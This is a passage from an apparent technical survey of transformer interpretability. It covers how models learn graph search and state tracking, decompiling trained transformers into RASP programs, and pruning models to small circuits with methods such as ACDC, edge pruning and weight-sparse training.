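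### Searching a graph

Ma and Sojoudi point out that a tree has at most one path between any two nodes, so finding it takes little search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) used directed graphs without cycles, where paths can branch and rejoin. The prompt gives the edges, a start node and a goal, and the model has to name the next node on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by the lookahead, the number of steps the model must search to tell the correct next node from the wrong ones.

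Accuracy depended heavily on the training graphs. Randomly drawn graphs rarely need a lookahead of more than one or two, and a six-layer model with one head per layer, trained on 883 million of them, was unreliable at larger lookaheads. When Saparov and colleagues generated graphs with lookaheads spread evenly from 1 to 20, and removed patterns that would let the model guess, the same architecture became almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes. A model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but no higher.

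They propose that the model merges paths. The position for each node holds the set of nodes reachable from it within some number of steps, and all positions extend their sets in parallel. Suppose a path runs from node 1 through 2, 3 and so on to 9. At first, the position for node 1 holds only node 2. Merging with the set at node 2 adds node 3. By then the set at node 3 extends to node 5, so merging with it extends node 1's set to node 5. In the next layer, merging with the set at node 5 extends it to node 9. Three merges therefore cover eight steps.

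Saparov and colleagues looked for this circuit by changing individual attention weights and recording which changes affected the answer. They then changed the input tokens to see what information each important weight depended on. They counted an input as explained if an unbroken chain of merges carried all of the path's nodes to the final position. Across 2,000 inputs, merging explained almost all the examples in the successful models, while an untrained control showed no sign of it. The models may also use other methods.

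Many merges combined sets smaller than the largest available. The model had more layers than its graphs required, so it didn't need to double the sets with every merge. This may also explain why the model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 didn't reach 16, which repeated perfect doubling would have allowed.

Larger graphs were much harder to learn. For eight-layer models trained on 236 million examples, the share of 14 random seeds that learned the task fell towards zero as the maximum graph size rose. Larger models did not solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, they reached a plateau sooner, but model size had no clear relation to the amount of training needed to get past it. A lack of depth can't be the whole explanation, because the six-layer model handled 41 nodes after training on almost four times as many examples.

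When models wrote out the search, they no longer needed extra layers, but they were still difficult to train. Three-layer models learned to continue a depth-first search at every graph size tested, though learning became harder as the graphs grew. Larger models learned this from fewer examples but used more computation overall.

Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training will not make future transformers solve search, though they say much larger models might. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that making small models somewhat larger doesn't help on this task. Later results are mixed. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) puts the edges in the training data instead of the prompt and finds that success depends on the shape of the graph. Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer model learned depth-first search on 16 nodes, but they had fixed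 much of its circuit in advance.

### Repeating the same layer

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times, feeding the block's output back in as its input, so it can do more steps without more parameters. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a construction by Saunshi and colleagues in which a single looped layer solves p-hop induction in ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 passes. This construction has the same depth as Sanford and colleagues', but its layer has up to three heads instead of one.

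A trained looped model does not have to work like this. *Inside the Loop* (2026) contrasts two possibilities. The model may run an algorithm that advances by a fixed number of hops on each pass, or it may only use fewer parameters to imitate a deeper ordinary network. The task is to follow pointers through a permutation. Every intermediate node is known, so probes and patching can show when each one appears. Doubling would be a third possibility, in which each pass adds more hops than the one before.

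Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, built a one-layer looped model with 280 parameters that runs a step-by-step algorithm to evaluate bracketed Boolean expressions. On each pass, it replaces the most deeply nested bracketed expressions with their values. The expression ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)) becomes (1 AND 1) after one pass and 1 after two. The model stops when no brackets remain, so the number of passes equals the depth of nesting.

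Ito and colleagues first set the weights by hand and proved that the model is correct at any depth. They then trained the same architecture from random weights on expressions of depth 1 and 2. Training reached an exact solution for Boolean expressions with nine of ten seeds. The trained models scored 100% at every depth from 3 to 30, with 100 problems per depth. Larger versions did equally well on modular arithmetic and on ListOps, a task with nested operations such as maximum and minimum, where the longest input had 41,389 tokens.

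Ito and colleagues report that the number of passes grows approximately with the logarithm of the input length, but this depends on the test problems. In their tests, the length of expressions grew exponentially with depth. In a chain of nested brackets, depth can instead be proportional to length, up to about a third of the number of tokens. Even in the tests, the deepest problems took 30 passes, while the base-2 logarithm of the longest Boolean input's length, 7,441 tokens, is about 13. Evaluating Boolean expressions is in NC¹, so circuits of logarithmic depth exist even for long chains. This model doesn't use them, because it removes only one level of brackets per pass.

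The architecture also contains much of the algorithm. Its position code finds the deepest brackets by counting, its attention stays within one pair of brackets, and the training method forces many of its weights to take whole-number values. Ordinary looped transformers trained on the same problems did far worse, even with the correct number of passes, so looping alone doesn't ensure that training finds a step that works when repeated. On Boolean expressions, their accuracy fell from at least 97% at depth 2 to between 50% and 61% at depth 3, where guessing gives 50%.

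### Harder kinds of step

The kind of step matters as well as the number. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), published in November, introduces StateBench, in which a model has to track the values of several variables through a list of assignments. The benchmark has four tiers:

- A variable gets a value once and keeps it.
- An assignment can overwrite a variable with a new constant.
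- An assignment can change a variable by a fixed amount, as in x = x + 5, with the values wrapping around.
- Two variables can swap values, as in the cup task.

All four versions of a problem come from the same source, so they have the same number of variables and assignments. According to the paper's theorems, an idealized transformer with logarithmic precision can handle the first three tiers at any length with a fixed number of layers. A separate block of layers handles each simple component of the tracking problem, so the depth depends on how complicated the rules are, not on the number of assignments. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed number of layers can handle swaps among five or more variables at every length.

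Trained transformers fall short of this. Models with 275 million parameters, trained on 8 to 256 assignments, did well on the first two tiers at those lengths. With rotary position codes, a common way to encode relative position, they continued to do well up to roughly ten times the training length, then got worse. Without position codes, they failed once sequences were longer than in training. Neither version fully learned the swap tier, even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent architecture, generalized perfectly to 64,000 assignments on the first three tiers. It also learned the swap tier at the training lengths, but failed on much longer sequences.

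The poor result on swaps seems to conflict with the results of Li and colleagues, whose smaller transformers learned to track shuffles of five objects. Differences in training probably explain some of the gap. Li and colleagues gave their models the correct arrangement after every shuffle, so the models could learn short sequences first and extend the same circuit to longer ones. StateBench provides only the final state, and its sequences are longer and mix swaps with other assignments.

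Commercial models show a similar split. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6 did well on the two easy tiers, but fell to chance on the two hard ones when the inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. These reasoning models can write out intermediate steps, so their failures don't measure circuit depth within one forward pass.

### Why depth grows at different rates

The table compares how far a fixed number of layers, or passes through one layer, can take each model.

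| Task | Layers | Steps within reach | Effect of one more layer or pass | Evidence for the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-hop, ample data | 2–6 | 1 to at least 16 hops | about doubles the reach | attention patterns |
| k-hop, 1,000 strings | 6 | 3 hops | adds one hop | attention patterns |
| Shuffles | 12 | about 100 shuffles | doubles the reach | patching and probing |
| Graph search | 6 | lookahead of 20 | up to doubles the reach | changes to attention and inputs |
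| Tree paths | 6 | 5 edges, plus sub-paths and guesses | adds one edge | causal scrubbing |
| Bracketed expressions | 1, looped | any depth, tested to 30 | adds one level | proof for the hand-set weights |

Doubling requires many positions to build partial results at the same time. In the k-hop and shuffling tasks, each position needs information only from earlier positions, which a language model's attention can supply. Saparov and colleagues let every position attend to every other, so any node could extend its set.

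The tree model could attend only to earlier positions, and Brinkmann and colleagues restricted their analysis to edge lists that run from the leaves up to the root. The edge above any given edge comes later in these lists, so the position that holds an edge can't look up its parent's parent. Only positions near the end of the prompt can follow parents far up the tree, and the model stores its extra sub-paths there. Following parents is a series of hops, so with doubling, six layers would be enough for any path in a 16-node tree. The one-edge-per-layer circuit may therefore reflect the order of the prompt more than the difficulty of the task. Training the same model with attention in both directions would test this.

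Even where doubling is possible, models learn it only if training favors it. The k-hop models learned doubling with ample data, but with little data they learned to take one hop per layer. Saparov and colleagues' models used weaker merges when they had layers to spare, and the shuffling models did not learn the constant-depth solution for three objects. A better test of the minimum depth would be to retrain each model with fewer and fewer layers until it failed, as Sanford and colleagues in effect did for k-hop. We know how the circuits in the shuffling and tree models use their layers, but not how few layers would be enough.

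## Programs extracted from trained transformers

Researchers can rewrite a trained network as a program and delete every unnecessary line, instead of retraining a network with fewer layers. The remaining program is a pruned circuit, and its size is its number of lines of code. "Minimal" here means the shortest program found for one trained model.

### A programming language for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a language in which every variable holds one value per token position. It has three main kinds of operation:

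- *Select* compares positions. It checks a condition, such as "the key is smaller than the query", for every pair of positions and records which pairs satisfy it. This corresponds to a head's attention pattern.
- *Aggregate* averages the values at the positions that each position has selected, which corresponds to the head's output.
- *Per-position functions* compute a new value from the values already at that position, as an MLP does.

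To sort the list 14, 6, 9, a RASP program first selects, for each number, all the smaller ones and counts them, which gives 2, 0 and 1. These counts are the numbers' places in the sorted list, counting from zero. For each place, the program then selects the number whose count equals that place and copies it there, giving 6, 9, 14. The program needs two attention layers for a list of any length.

A program like this gives an upper bound on the depth of the smallest transformer for a task. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the sizes their programs required on eight tasks, and the best of four runs reached at least 96% accuracy on each. Removing a layer cut average accuracy at reversing a string from 99.9% to 23.1%, but accuracy at sorting fell only from 99.8% to 99.0%. The one-layer sorters attended almost evenly to the whole list. They apparently counted how often each symbol occurred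 and derived the sorted list from the counts, which is feasible with a small alphabet. So sorting can be done with fewer layers than the two in the program, and training found a different solution.

### From program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler lists the program's operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then converts each operation into an attention head or an MLP, assigns these to layers, and writes the weights. Because researchers know the compiled model's circuit in advance, they can use the model to test methods for finding circuits, as Conmy and colleagues did with ACDC.

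Compiled models are larger than they need to be, because each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. For a program that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", Tracr uses 14 dimensions. Lindner and colleagues reduced this to six without hurting the model's performance. They trained a single matrix that compresses the residual stream and left all other weights fixed.

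They also compressed a sorting model. Even this restricted kind of training changed the model's internal computation so that it no longer followed its program exactly, though it still sorted almost perfectly. The original model stores each number's target place by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed model seems to store it as a single number.

### The length-generalization conjecture

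In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjectured that if a short RASP-L program solves a task at every length, a transformer trained on short inputs will tend to generalize to longer ones. RASP-L is a version of RASP in which a position normally selects only from itself and earlier positions.

According to the conjecture, some models generalize because they have learned the short program. But even when a task has a short program, the trained model may not use it, as the one-layer sorters show. To test the explanation, we need to extract a program from the weights.

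### From weights to program

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for extracting programs from trained transformers. The method first rewrites the whole network in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP whose attention uses softmax weights, as real transformers do.

The rewriting works because the residual stream is a sum of a token vector, a position vector and the layers' outputs. D-RASP keeps these terms as separate variables. In the first layer, the attention score between two positions then splits into four parts, which compare token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The rows and columns of the matrices for these comparisons stand for particular tokens or positions, so people can read them.

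The obstacle is layer norm, which rescales the vector before each attention layer and MLP. It divides by a number that depends on the whole vector, so the terms no longer contribute separately. Huang and colleagues replace this number with a trained constant and check whether the model still behaves nearly the same. They prove that if the replacement is exact, the program computes the same thing as the network.

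With four heads per layer, the literal translation of a one-layer network is 56 lines long, and that of a four-layer network is 16,201,616 lines, about 16 million of them in the last layer. The length grows this quickly because each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 at the input to 20,000 after four layers, and every head compares all pairs of variables available to it. These totals depend only on the number of layers and heads and on how the translation treats the MLPs, not on the task.

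Most of the lines are unnecessary, and the method removes them by training a switch for each connection. Training penalizes both connections that stay on and departures from the original model's predictions. The method starts with large groups of lines to avoid writing out the full program.

Finally, the method tries to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with simple operations from a library, such as "select the position just before this one" or "keep only the largest entry". This worked for 34% of the select operations and 19% of the MLP operations in the published programs. People have to interpret the rest from tables and sample inputs.

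### What 90% match accuracy means

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program's match accuracy is at least 90%. Match accuracy is the share of random inputs, up to 150 tokens long, on which the program and the model make the same prediction at every scored position, so a program also has to reproduce the model's mistakes. Bakalova (2026), in a summary under the same title, instead describes the programs as keeping over 90% of the model's performance.

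The 90% threshold is stricter for long answers than for short ones. If errors are independent, a sorting program must agree with the model on about 99.8% of individual tokens to match it on 90% of 50-number lists. For single-token answers, the program only needs to agree on 90% of tokens.

Programs can also pass without handling rare cases. An addition program, for example, could pass easily without the parts that deal with long carry chains. The threshold applies to the pruned program, before the final simplification, which sometimes lowers the match further. One counting program saw its match fall from 94% to 86%.

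### Which models could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with one, two or four layers on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. For the formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, the model had to predict every symbol that could come next at each position. Training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and test inputs had 51 to 150. For each task, they tried many model sizes and training settings and kept the model that generalized best, along with some others for comparison.

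| | Tasks | Best model generalized | Generalized and decompiled | Did not generalize but decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 11 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 | 0 |

Some of these results are less informative than others. Three of the nine decompiled languages need no attention at all, because the current symbol determines which symbols may follow, or the same symbols are always allowed. Among the failures, the best model for binary addition solved only half the problems even at training lengths, so there may have been no working algorithm to extract.

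The clearest example of a reduction in size is the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string. The one-layer and four-layer models, with their 56 and 16,201,616 lines, both reduce to the same three:

1. Average all the tokens so far, which gives each symbol's share of the string.
2. Use these shares as the scores for the answer.
3. Apply the softmax.

The predicted symbol is the one with the largest share. The four-layer model has 16 heads and four MLPs, but one head is enough to reproduce its answers.

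Ten one-layer models trained from different random seeds also yielded this program, although pruning them left seven different component graphs. The program doesn't specify which head does the averaging, so models whose circuits look different can share the same program.

The table shows the size of some other extracted programs.

| Task | Layers in the network | Layers the program uses | Lines | Match accuracy |
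|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting numbers | 1 | 1 | 5 | 90% |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 4 | 1 | 7 | 97% |
| Copying a string with no repeated pair | 2 | 2 | 9 | 91% |
| Brackets nested up to 2 deep | 1 | 1 | 9 | 100% |
| Brackets nested up to 4 deep | 1 | 1 | 4 | 99% |
| Brackets nested up to 12 deep | 4 | 1 | 14 | 99% |

Spare layers often go unused, and none of these programs gets longer with longer inputs. But the number of lines is a poor measure of a task's difficulty. The program for brackets nested up to two deep is more than twice as long as the program for the harder language, with brackets nested up to four deep. A short program can also contain a lot of information. The five-line sorting program includes a table with more than 22,000 entries, one for each pair of the 150 possible numbers.

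### Sorting one number at a time

The extracted sorting program differs from both the two-layer RASP program and the counting method of the one-layer sorters. The model receives a list and writes the sorted version one number at a time, so at each step it only has to find the next number.

Suppose the list is 31, 12, 27. After the separator that ends the list, attention favours the smallest number, so the model writes 12. From then on, the latest number written acts as the query. The table gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the query and lower scores to those further above it, so 12 leads to 27, and 27 leads to 31. The MLP keeps only the largest entry in the resulting average. When the query is 31, the list has no larger number, so attention spreads out, and the MLP converts this pattern into the end-of-answer symbol.

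One layer is enough to sort the list because the model's output so far shows how much of the list it has sorted. The tiny addition models that write the units digit first use their own output in a similar way.

### Counting brackets

The bracket languages here have one kind of bracket, written "a" for opening and "b" for closing. To decide what can come next, the model needs only the current depth, which is the number of a's minus the number of b's. But attention produces averages, so it gives the share of each symbol, not the count.

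The depth-4 program solves this with the marker at the start of the input. After the string a, a, b, a, the five tokens consist of three a's, one b and the marker, so the shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The difference between the first two shares is twice the marker's share, which means that the depth is 2. An MLP then applies three rules:

- Another a may follow if the difference is less than four times the marker's share.
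- A b may follow if the a's outnumber the b's.
- The string may end if the two are equal.

The marker appears exactly once, so its share gives the size of one step in depth. This share shrinks as the string grows, reaching 1/151 after 150 symbols, so the MLP has to distinguish values that differ by less than 0.01. This may be why the original model scored 100% on strings of up to 100 symbols but 98.3% on longer ones.

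### What a failed decompilation shows

Huang and colleagues argue that when a model can't be decompiled, it probably doesn't contain a short program. Besides the link with generalization, they have some evidence from the models that had failed. Most of these still needed a dense network of connections when they kept the original layer norm, so its linear replacement wasn't the only obstacle.

Decompilation failed at the layer-norm step for all five languages whose models generalized but weren't decompiled. One is the language of brackets nested up to three deep. Its model scored 100% at every length tested, and the depth-4 program with "four times" changed to "three times" is an obvious short program for the task. The failure shows that this model relies on layer norm, but not that the task lacks a short program or even that the model lacks a simple method.

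Another of the five is equivalent to remembering the last value written to a memory cell. Theory predicts the failure, because a RASP dialect that researchers use to predict length generalization can't express this language. It is unclear why the model generalized at all, but Huang and colleagues suggest that their random test strings were too easy.

Whether a model counts as decompilable also depends on the test lengths. Six models were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but did badly on the longest inputs, where a program also had to reproduce their erratic answers. When Huang and colleagues compared program and model only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, three of the six became decompilable. Decompilation still failed completely for the other three, even though their answers at those lengths were almost all correct.

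A short program makes generalization much more likely, but neither guarantees the other. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues trained ten models with different seeds on each of the eight algorithmic tasks on which models could generalize. They decompiled two models for interleaved majority votes, although none of the ten had generalized. For copying strings without repeated pairs, all ten generalized, but the researchers could decompile only seven.

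### The objection from bracket languages

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied harder bracket languages and warned against explaining a model one component at a time. Their strings contain two kinds of bracket, as in "[()]", so the model has to track which kind to close next. A textbook program keeps the open brackets on a stack and reads the top one. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to do this by attending to the last bracket still open.

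Wen and colleagues found that most trained models don't look like this. They trained two-layer models from 40 random starting points on strings of brackets nested up to four deep. All the models chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but their attention patterns on a sample string differed almost as much as random ones. For models without position codes, the average difference was 2.27, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

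They also proved why so many attention patterns work. A matched pair of brackets has no effect on what may come next, so the two brackets' contributions to the attention output must cancel. Under some assumptions about the first layer, a model must meet this condition to be correct at every length, and with a suitable MLP the condition is also sufficient. Even uniform attention can satisfy it. Models with fixed uniform attention reached over 99% accuracy, although their attention patterns carry no information about the task.

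A separate theorem shows that deleting some of the weights in a large enough random transformer can turn it into a close approximation of any given smaller transformer. Two networks that do different things can therefore share any one weight matrix, so examining that matrix alone can't show what either network does.

Decompilation avoids much of this objection because it tests a whole program against the model's behavior. In the depth-2 bracket model, for example, attention gives unequal weights to opening and closing brackets, so the attention pattern alone suggests that the model miscounts. Later steps correct for this, and the full program matches the model on essentially all test strings.

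But the newer results don't settle the matter for the languages that Wen and colleagues studied. With one kind of bracket, a model only has to count. Huang and colleagues did not try two kinds, where it also has to remember which bracket to close. Wen and colleagues' models did poorly on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length, and many of them might therefore not be decompilable. In their proofs, layer norm removes the effect of the string's length from the averages. A model that relied on this would fail the linear replacement. This might explain the depth-3 failure, but nobody has checked.

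Models with very different weights may still share an algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation, and generated 100 networks from each. They could usually tell which networks shared a program by comparing the networks' internal representations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four programs based on sorting had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another and 0.01 to the two based on counting. However, networks generated from the same program shared an algorithm by design, and Sun and Toneva note that in general one circuit can fit several algorithms.

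Trained models can also differ in the algorithm they use. Huang and colleagues extracted two programs from the same training run on copying strings without repeated pairs. The earlier program adds two separate attention scores to find a place in the input that matches the last two symbols. The later one combines each symbol with the two before it into one of 4,096 possible triples, then compares the triples. Both programs have nine lines. Both versions of the model copy almost perfectly, so further training made the method more complicated but not noticeably more accurate.

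## Pruning a model to its smallest working circuit

Researchers can also prune a network without first translating it into a program. In this section, "smallest" means the smallest pruned circuit inside a particular trained model.

### Searching for a circuit

To prune a model to a circuit, a researcher first chooses a task, a set of example inputs, and a target for how well the circuit must perform. The researcher also decides what counts as a node or an edge, and what value replaces a removed one. They then look for the smallest set of nodes or edges that meets the target.

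Researchers used to prune models to circuits by hand. ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, automates the process. It starts at the model's output and works back towards the input. At each node, it replaces the value arriving along one edge with the value from a different input, then measures how much the model's predictions change. It removes the edge if the change is below a set threshold and keeps it otherwise.

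One test case was the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small should continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges cover all five types of component in the hand-found circuit.

ACDC tests each edge only once, so its result can depend on the order of the tests. If two heads supply the same information, the model can lose either one but not both, and ACDC keeps whichever it tests last. It also tends to miss components that make the right answer less likely, such as some heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects. Removing these heads looks like an improvement when the target is a high score on the task.

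*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) tests all the edges together. It gives each edge a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the edge carries its normal value, at 0 it carries the value from an altered input, and in between it carries a blend of the two. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers at once, keeping the predictions close to the full model's while pushing most of the numbers towards 0. At the end, each number becomes 0 or 1.

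On the indirect-object task, edge pruning found a circuit as faithful as one found by ACDC, with less than half as many edges (1.2% of the model's edges instead of 3.2%). When both methods used 200 examples and removed 96.6% of the edges, ACDC took more than five hours and edge pruning took 46 minutes. The ACDC circuit's predictions were also almost four times as far from the full model's as the edge-pruning circuit's were, by a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions.

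Edge pruning also works on much larger models. Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to CodeLlama-13B on Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They found one circuit for prompts with only an instruction and another for prompts that also include three solved examples.

| | Edges | Accuracy | Same answer as the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, instruction only | 3,872,820 | 82% | 100% |
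| Its circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 90% |
| Full model, with solved examples | 3,872,820 | 89.25% | 100% |
| Its circuit | 1,464 | 87.25% | 91.25% |

Each circuit comes within three points of the full model's accuracy with less than 0.04% of the model's edges, but gives a different answer from the full model on about one problem in ten. The circuits are less simple than their edge counts suggest, because an edge here connects whole attention heads or MLPs and can carry thousands of numbers.

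### Training a model to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make circuits easier to isolate by changing how the model is trained. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training but over the first 80% for the largest, sparsest models. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights were nonzero by the end. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discourages representations that spread one concept across many neurons.

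Gao and colleagues trained the models, which resemble GPT-2, at OpenAI to predict Python code. They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, or whether "in" or a colon comes next in a loop's first line. Most of the tasks are algorithmic, but a few are closer to guesswork, such as predicting from a file's name whether the program will read the file or write to it.

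Nodes are much smaller here than in ACDC. A node is one neuron, one channel (a single entry of a vector) inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues train an on-off switch for every node, penalizing both errors on the task and the number of nodes left on. They freeze each switched-off node at its average value over the training data. The usual target is a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% on the right answer.

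On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicts code equally well. Gao and colleagues also checked that the circuits are necessary. When they removed a circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model running, performance on the task fell sharply.

Part of the sixteenfold difference may come from how Gao and colleagues count edges. They remove nodes, then count every nonzero weight between two remaining nodes as an edge. In a dense model, 100 neurons that read from 100 channels have 10,000 edges, whether or not the task needs them all. The same number of nodes in a sparse model has far fewer. Removing edges directly, which Gao and colleagues say would be better, might narrow the gap.

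Circuit size also depends on the model's size and sparsity. Allowing fewer nonzero weights in a model with a fixed total number of weights gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives both smaller circuits and better predictions, since training can select from more possible connections. Training on more data improves predictions but generally makes the circuits larger.

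Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

Small circuits for chosen tasks don't guarantee that the rest of the model is easy to understand. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes a test of single weights on all kinds of training text. A language model writes a short account of when a weight matters, which is then checked on new data. The accounts passed this check for 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models and 5–9% in two dense ones.

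### Closing a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. One sparse model handles this with 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first layer, two MLP neurons turn the opening mark into two signals. One signal is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Its query is about the same at every position, so the last position attends to the opening mark and copies the second signal from it.
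3. If the copied signal is positive, the score for a closing double mark rises. If it is negative, the score for a single mark rises.

The circuit has a depth of two, although the two layers it uses are far apart. It is also fairly self-contained, since its two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them.

One of the circuit's nodes has a similar meaning outside the task. Across the training data, its activation is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues picked this node as a clear example and say that not all nodes are so consistent.

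### Counting nested lists

In another task, the model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. Gao and colleagues reduced the circuit for this task to 7 nodes and 4 edges.

The circuit needs two attention heads in sequence. The first attends equally to all the tokens so far and averages a signal that is active only on opening brackets, so its output is the share of tokens that are opening brackets. This share serves as a measure of nesting depth. The second head turns the measure into a yes-or-no answer by using it as a query. A fixed extra score, called an attention sink, draws attention away from the tokens. If the measure is large enough, the tokens outweigh the sink and the head signals a nested list. Otherwise, the sink receives nearly all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing.

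The circuit can fail on longer inputs because it uses the share of tokens that are opening brackets, not the number of them. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, it correctly tells flat from nested lists of 10 tokens, since one opening bracket gives 0.1 and two give 0.2. But two opening brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the circuit treats the nested list as flat. The bracket-counting programs in the previous section avoid this problem by comparing the share of opening brackets with that of a start marker, since both shrink at the same rate in longer inputs.

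Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long nested lists. They tested lists of up to about 70 elements, and as the lists grew, the unpruned model began to close them with one bracket instead of two. They also predicted that an unmatched opening bracket in a comment would make the model close a flat list twice, and it did. These results are good evidence that the unpruned model uses this mechanism, because the pruning procedure didn't use such inputs. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may take averages too.

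A small pruned circuit therefore may not be correct for every input. This one is small partly because it has no step that corrects for length.

### Do harder tasks have larger circuits?

Gao and colleagues report circuit size only as an average over the 20 tasks, so their results can't answer this. The averages range from hundreds to thousands of edges depending on the model, so the two circuits above are unusually small. They chose their examples for apparent simplicity and spent about a day on each, partly removing leftover nodes by hand.

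The table compares the three circuits that they studied closely.

| Task | Main parts | Reported circuit | All edges of the main parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 12 nodes, 9 edges | 41 |
| Closing a nested list | 6 channels | 7 nodes, 4 edges | 283 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | not given | 100 |

The circuit for counting brackets is smaller than the one for matching quotation marks, even though counting brackets seems harder. But the two circuits come from different models, and Gao and colleagues simplified the bracket circuit much more. They left out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have another 1,217 edges, and rescaled some of the remaining nodes to compensate. They argue that the omitted parts are mostly redundant. For example, one layer largely amplifies a signal from the previous layer.

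In the third task, the model has to track whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigned its value. A later head attends to that copied name and copies the type from there. This resembles the induction circuit, which also has two steps.

A fair comparison would use one model, one loss target and one pruning method, and vary only the number of steps in the task. Even then, redundancy could make the result hard to interpret. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes five-layer transformers trained to apply the induction step twice. In one of them, a greedy search kept seven units, each a particular direction in the weights. Four make up the standard induction mechanism, and the other three seem to play a supporting, partly redundant role.

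### Circuits that the full model doesn't use

A pruned circuit can perform a task in a way that the full model doesn't. Drori found this problem in weight-sparse transformers, in a replication cited in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026).

Drori trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks, including choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori measured circuit size in nodes rather than edges, so the original result doesn't depend entirely on how Gao and colleagues count edges. On one task, however, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller than on the other two tasks.

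Drori then invented a nonsense version of the pronoun task, where the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gets this right more than 95% of the time, while the real task needs about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The extra nodes are somewhat reassuring, but the model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule. A good score from a small circuit therefore doesn't prove that the full model contains that circuit.

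Choosing which nodes to keep is itself a form of training. There are about 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 10,000, and a search among so many subsets may find one that happens to produce the desired answers. Conmy and colleagues saw a related problem when they ran pruning methods on networks whose trained weights they had reset. Some methods still found subnetworks that partly reproduced the original behavior, though they did better on the trained networks.

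Individual nodes can also change roles. In one of Drori's circuits, a node responds to male names in the full model but to female names after pruning. Another node separates questions from statements only in the pruned model.

An attention head in the pronoun circuit shows how such changes can arise. In the full model, the head uses its query and key nodes to find the name and attends strongly to it. The pruned circuit lacks this step because the search has removed all of those nodes, so the head attends to every token equally. It still works because its remaining value nodes are active almost only on names, so averaging over all tokens passes on little else.

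The clearest failure involves a simplified version of indirect object identification. Given "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model should continue with "him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so two rules fit equally well:

- match the gender of the first name
- choose the opposite of the second name's gender

The rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model is right on 81% of these pairs, compared with 89% of mixed pairs, so it can't be relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs met the loss target. Many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong on same-gender pairs, as they would be if they followed the second rule.

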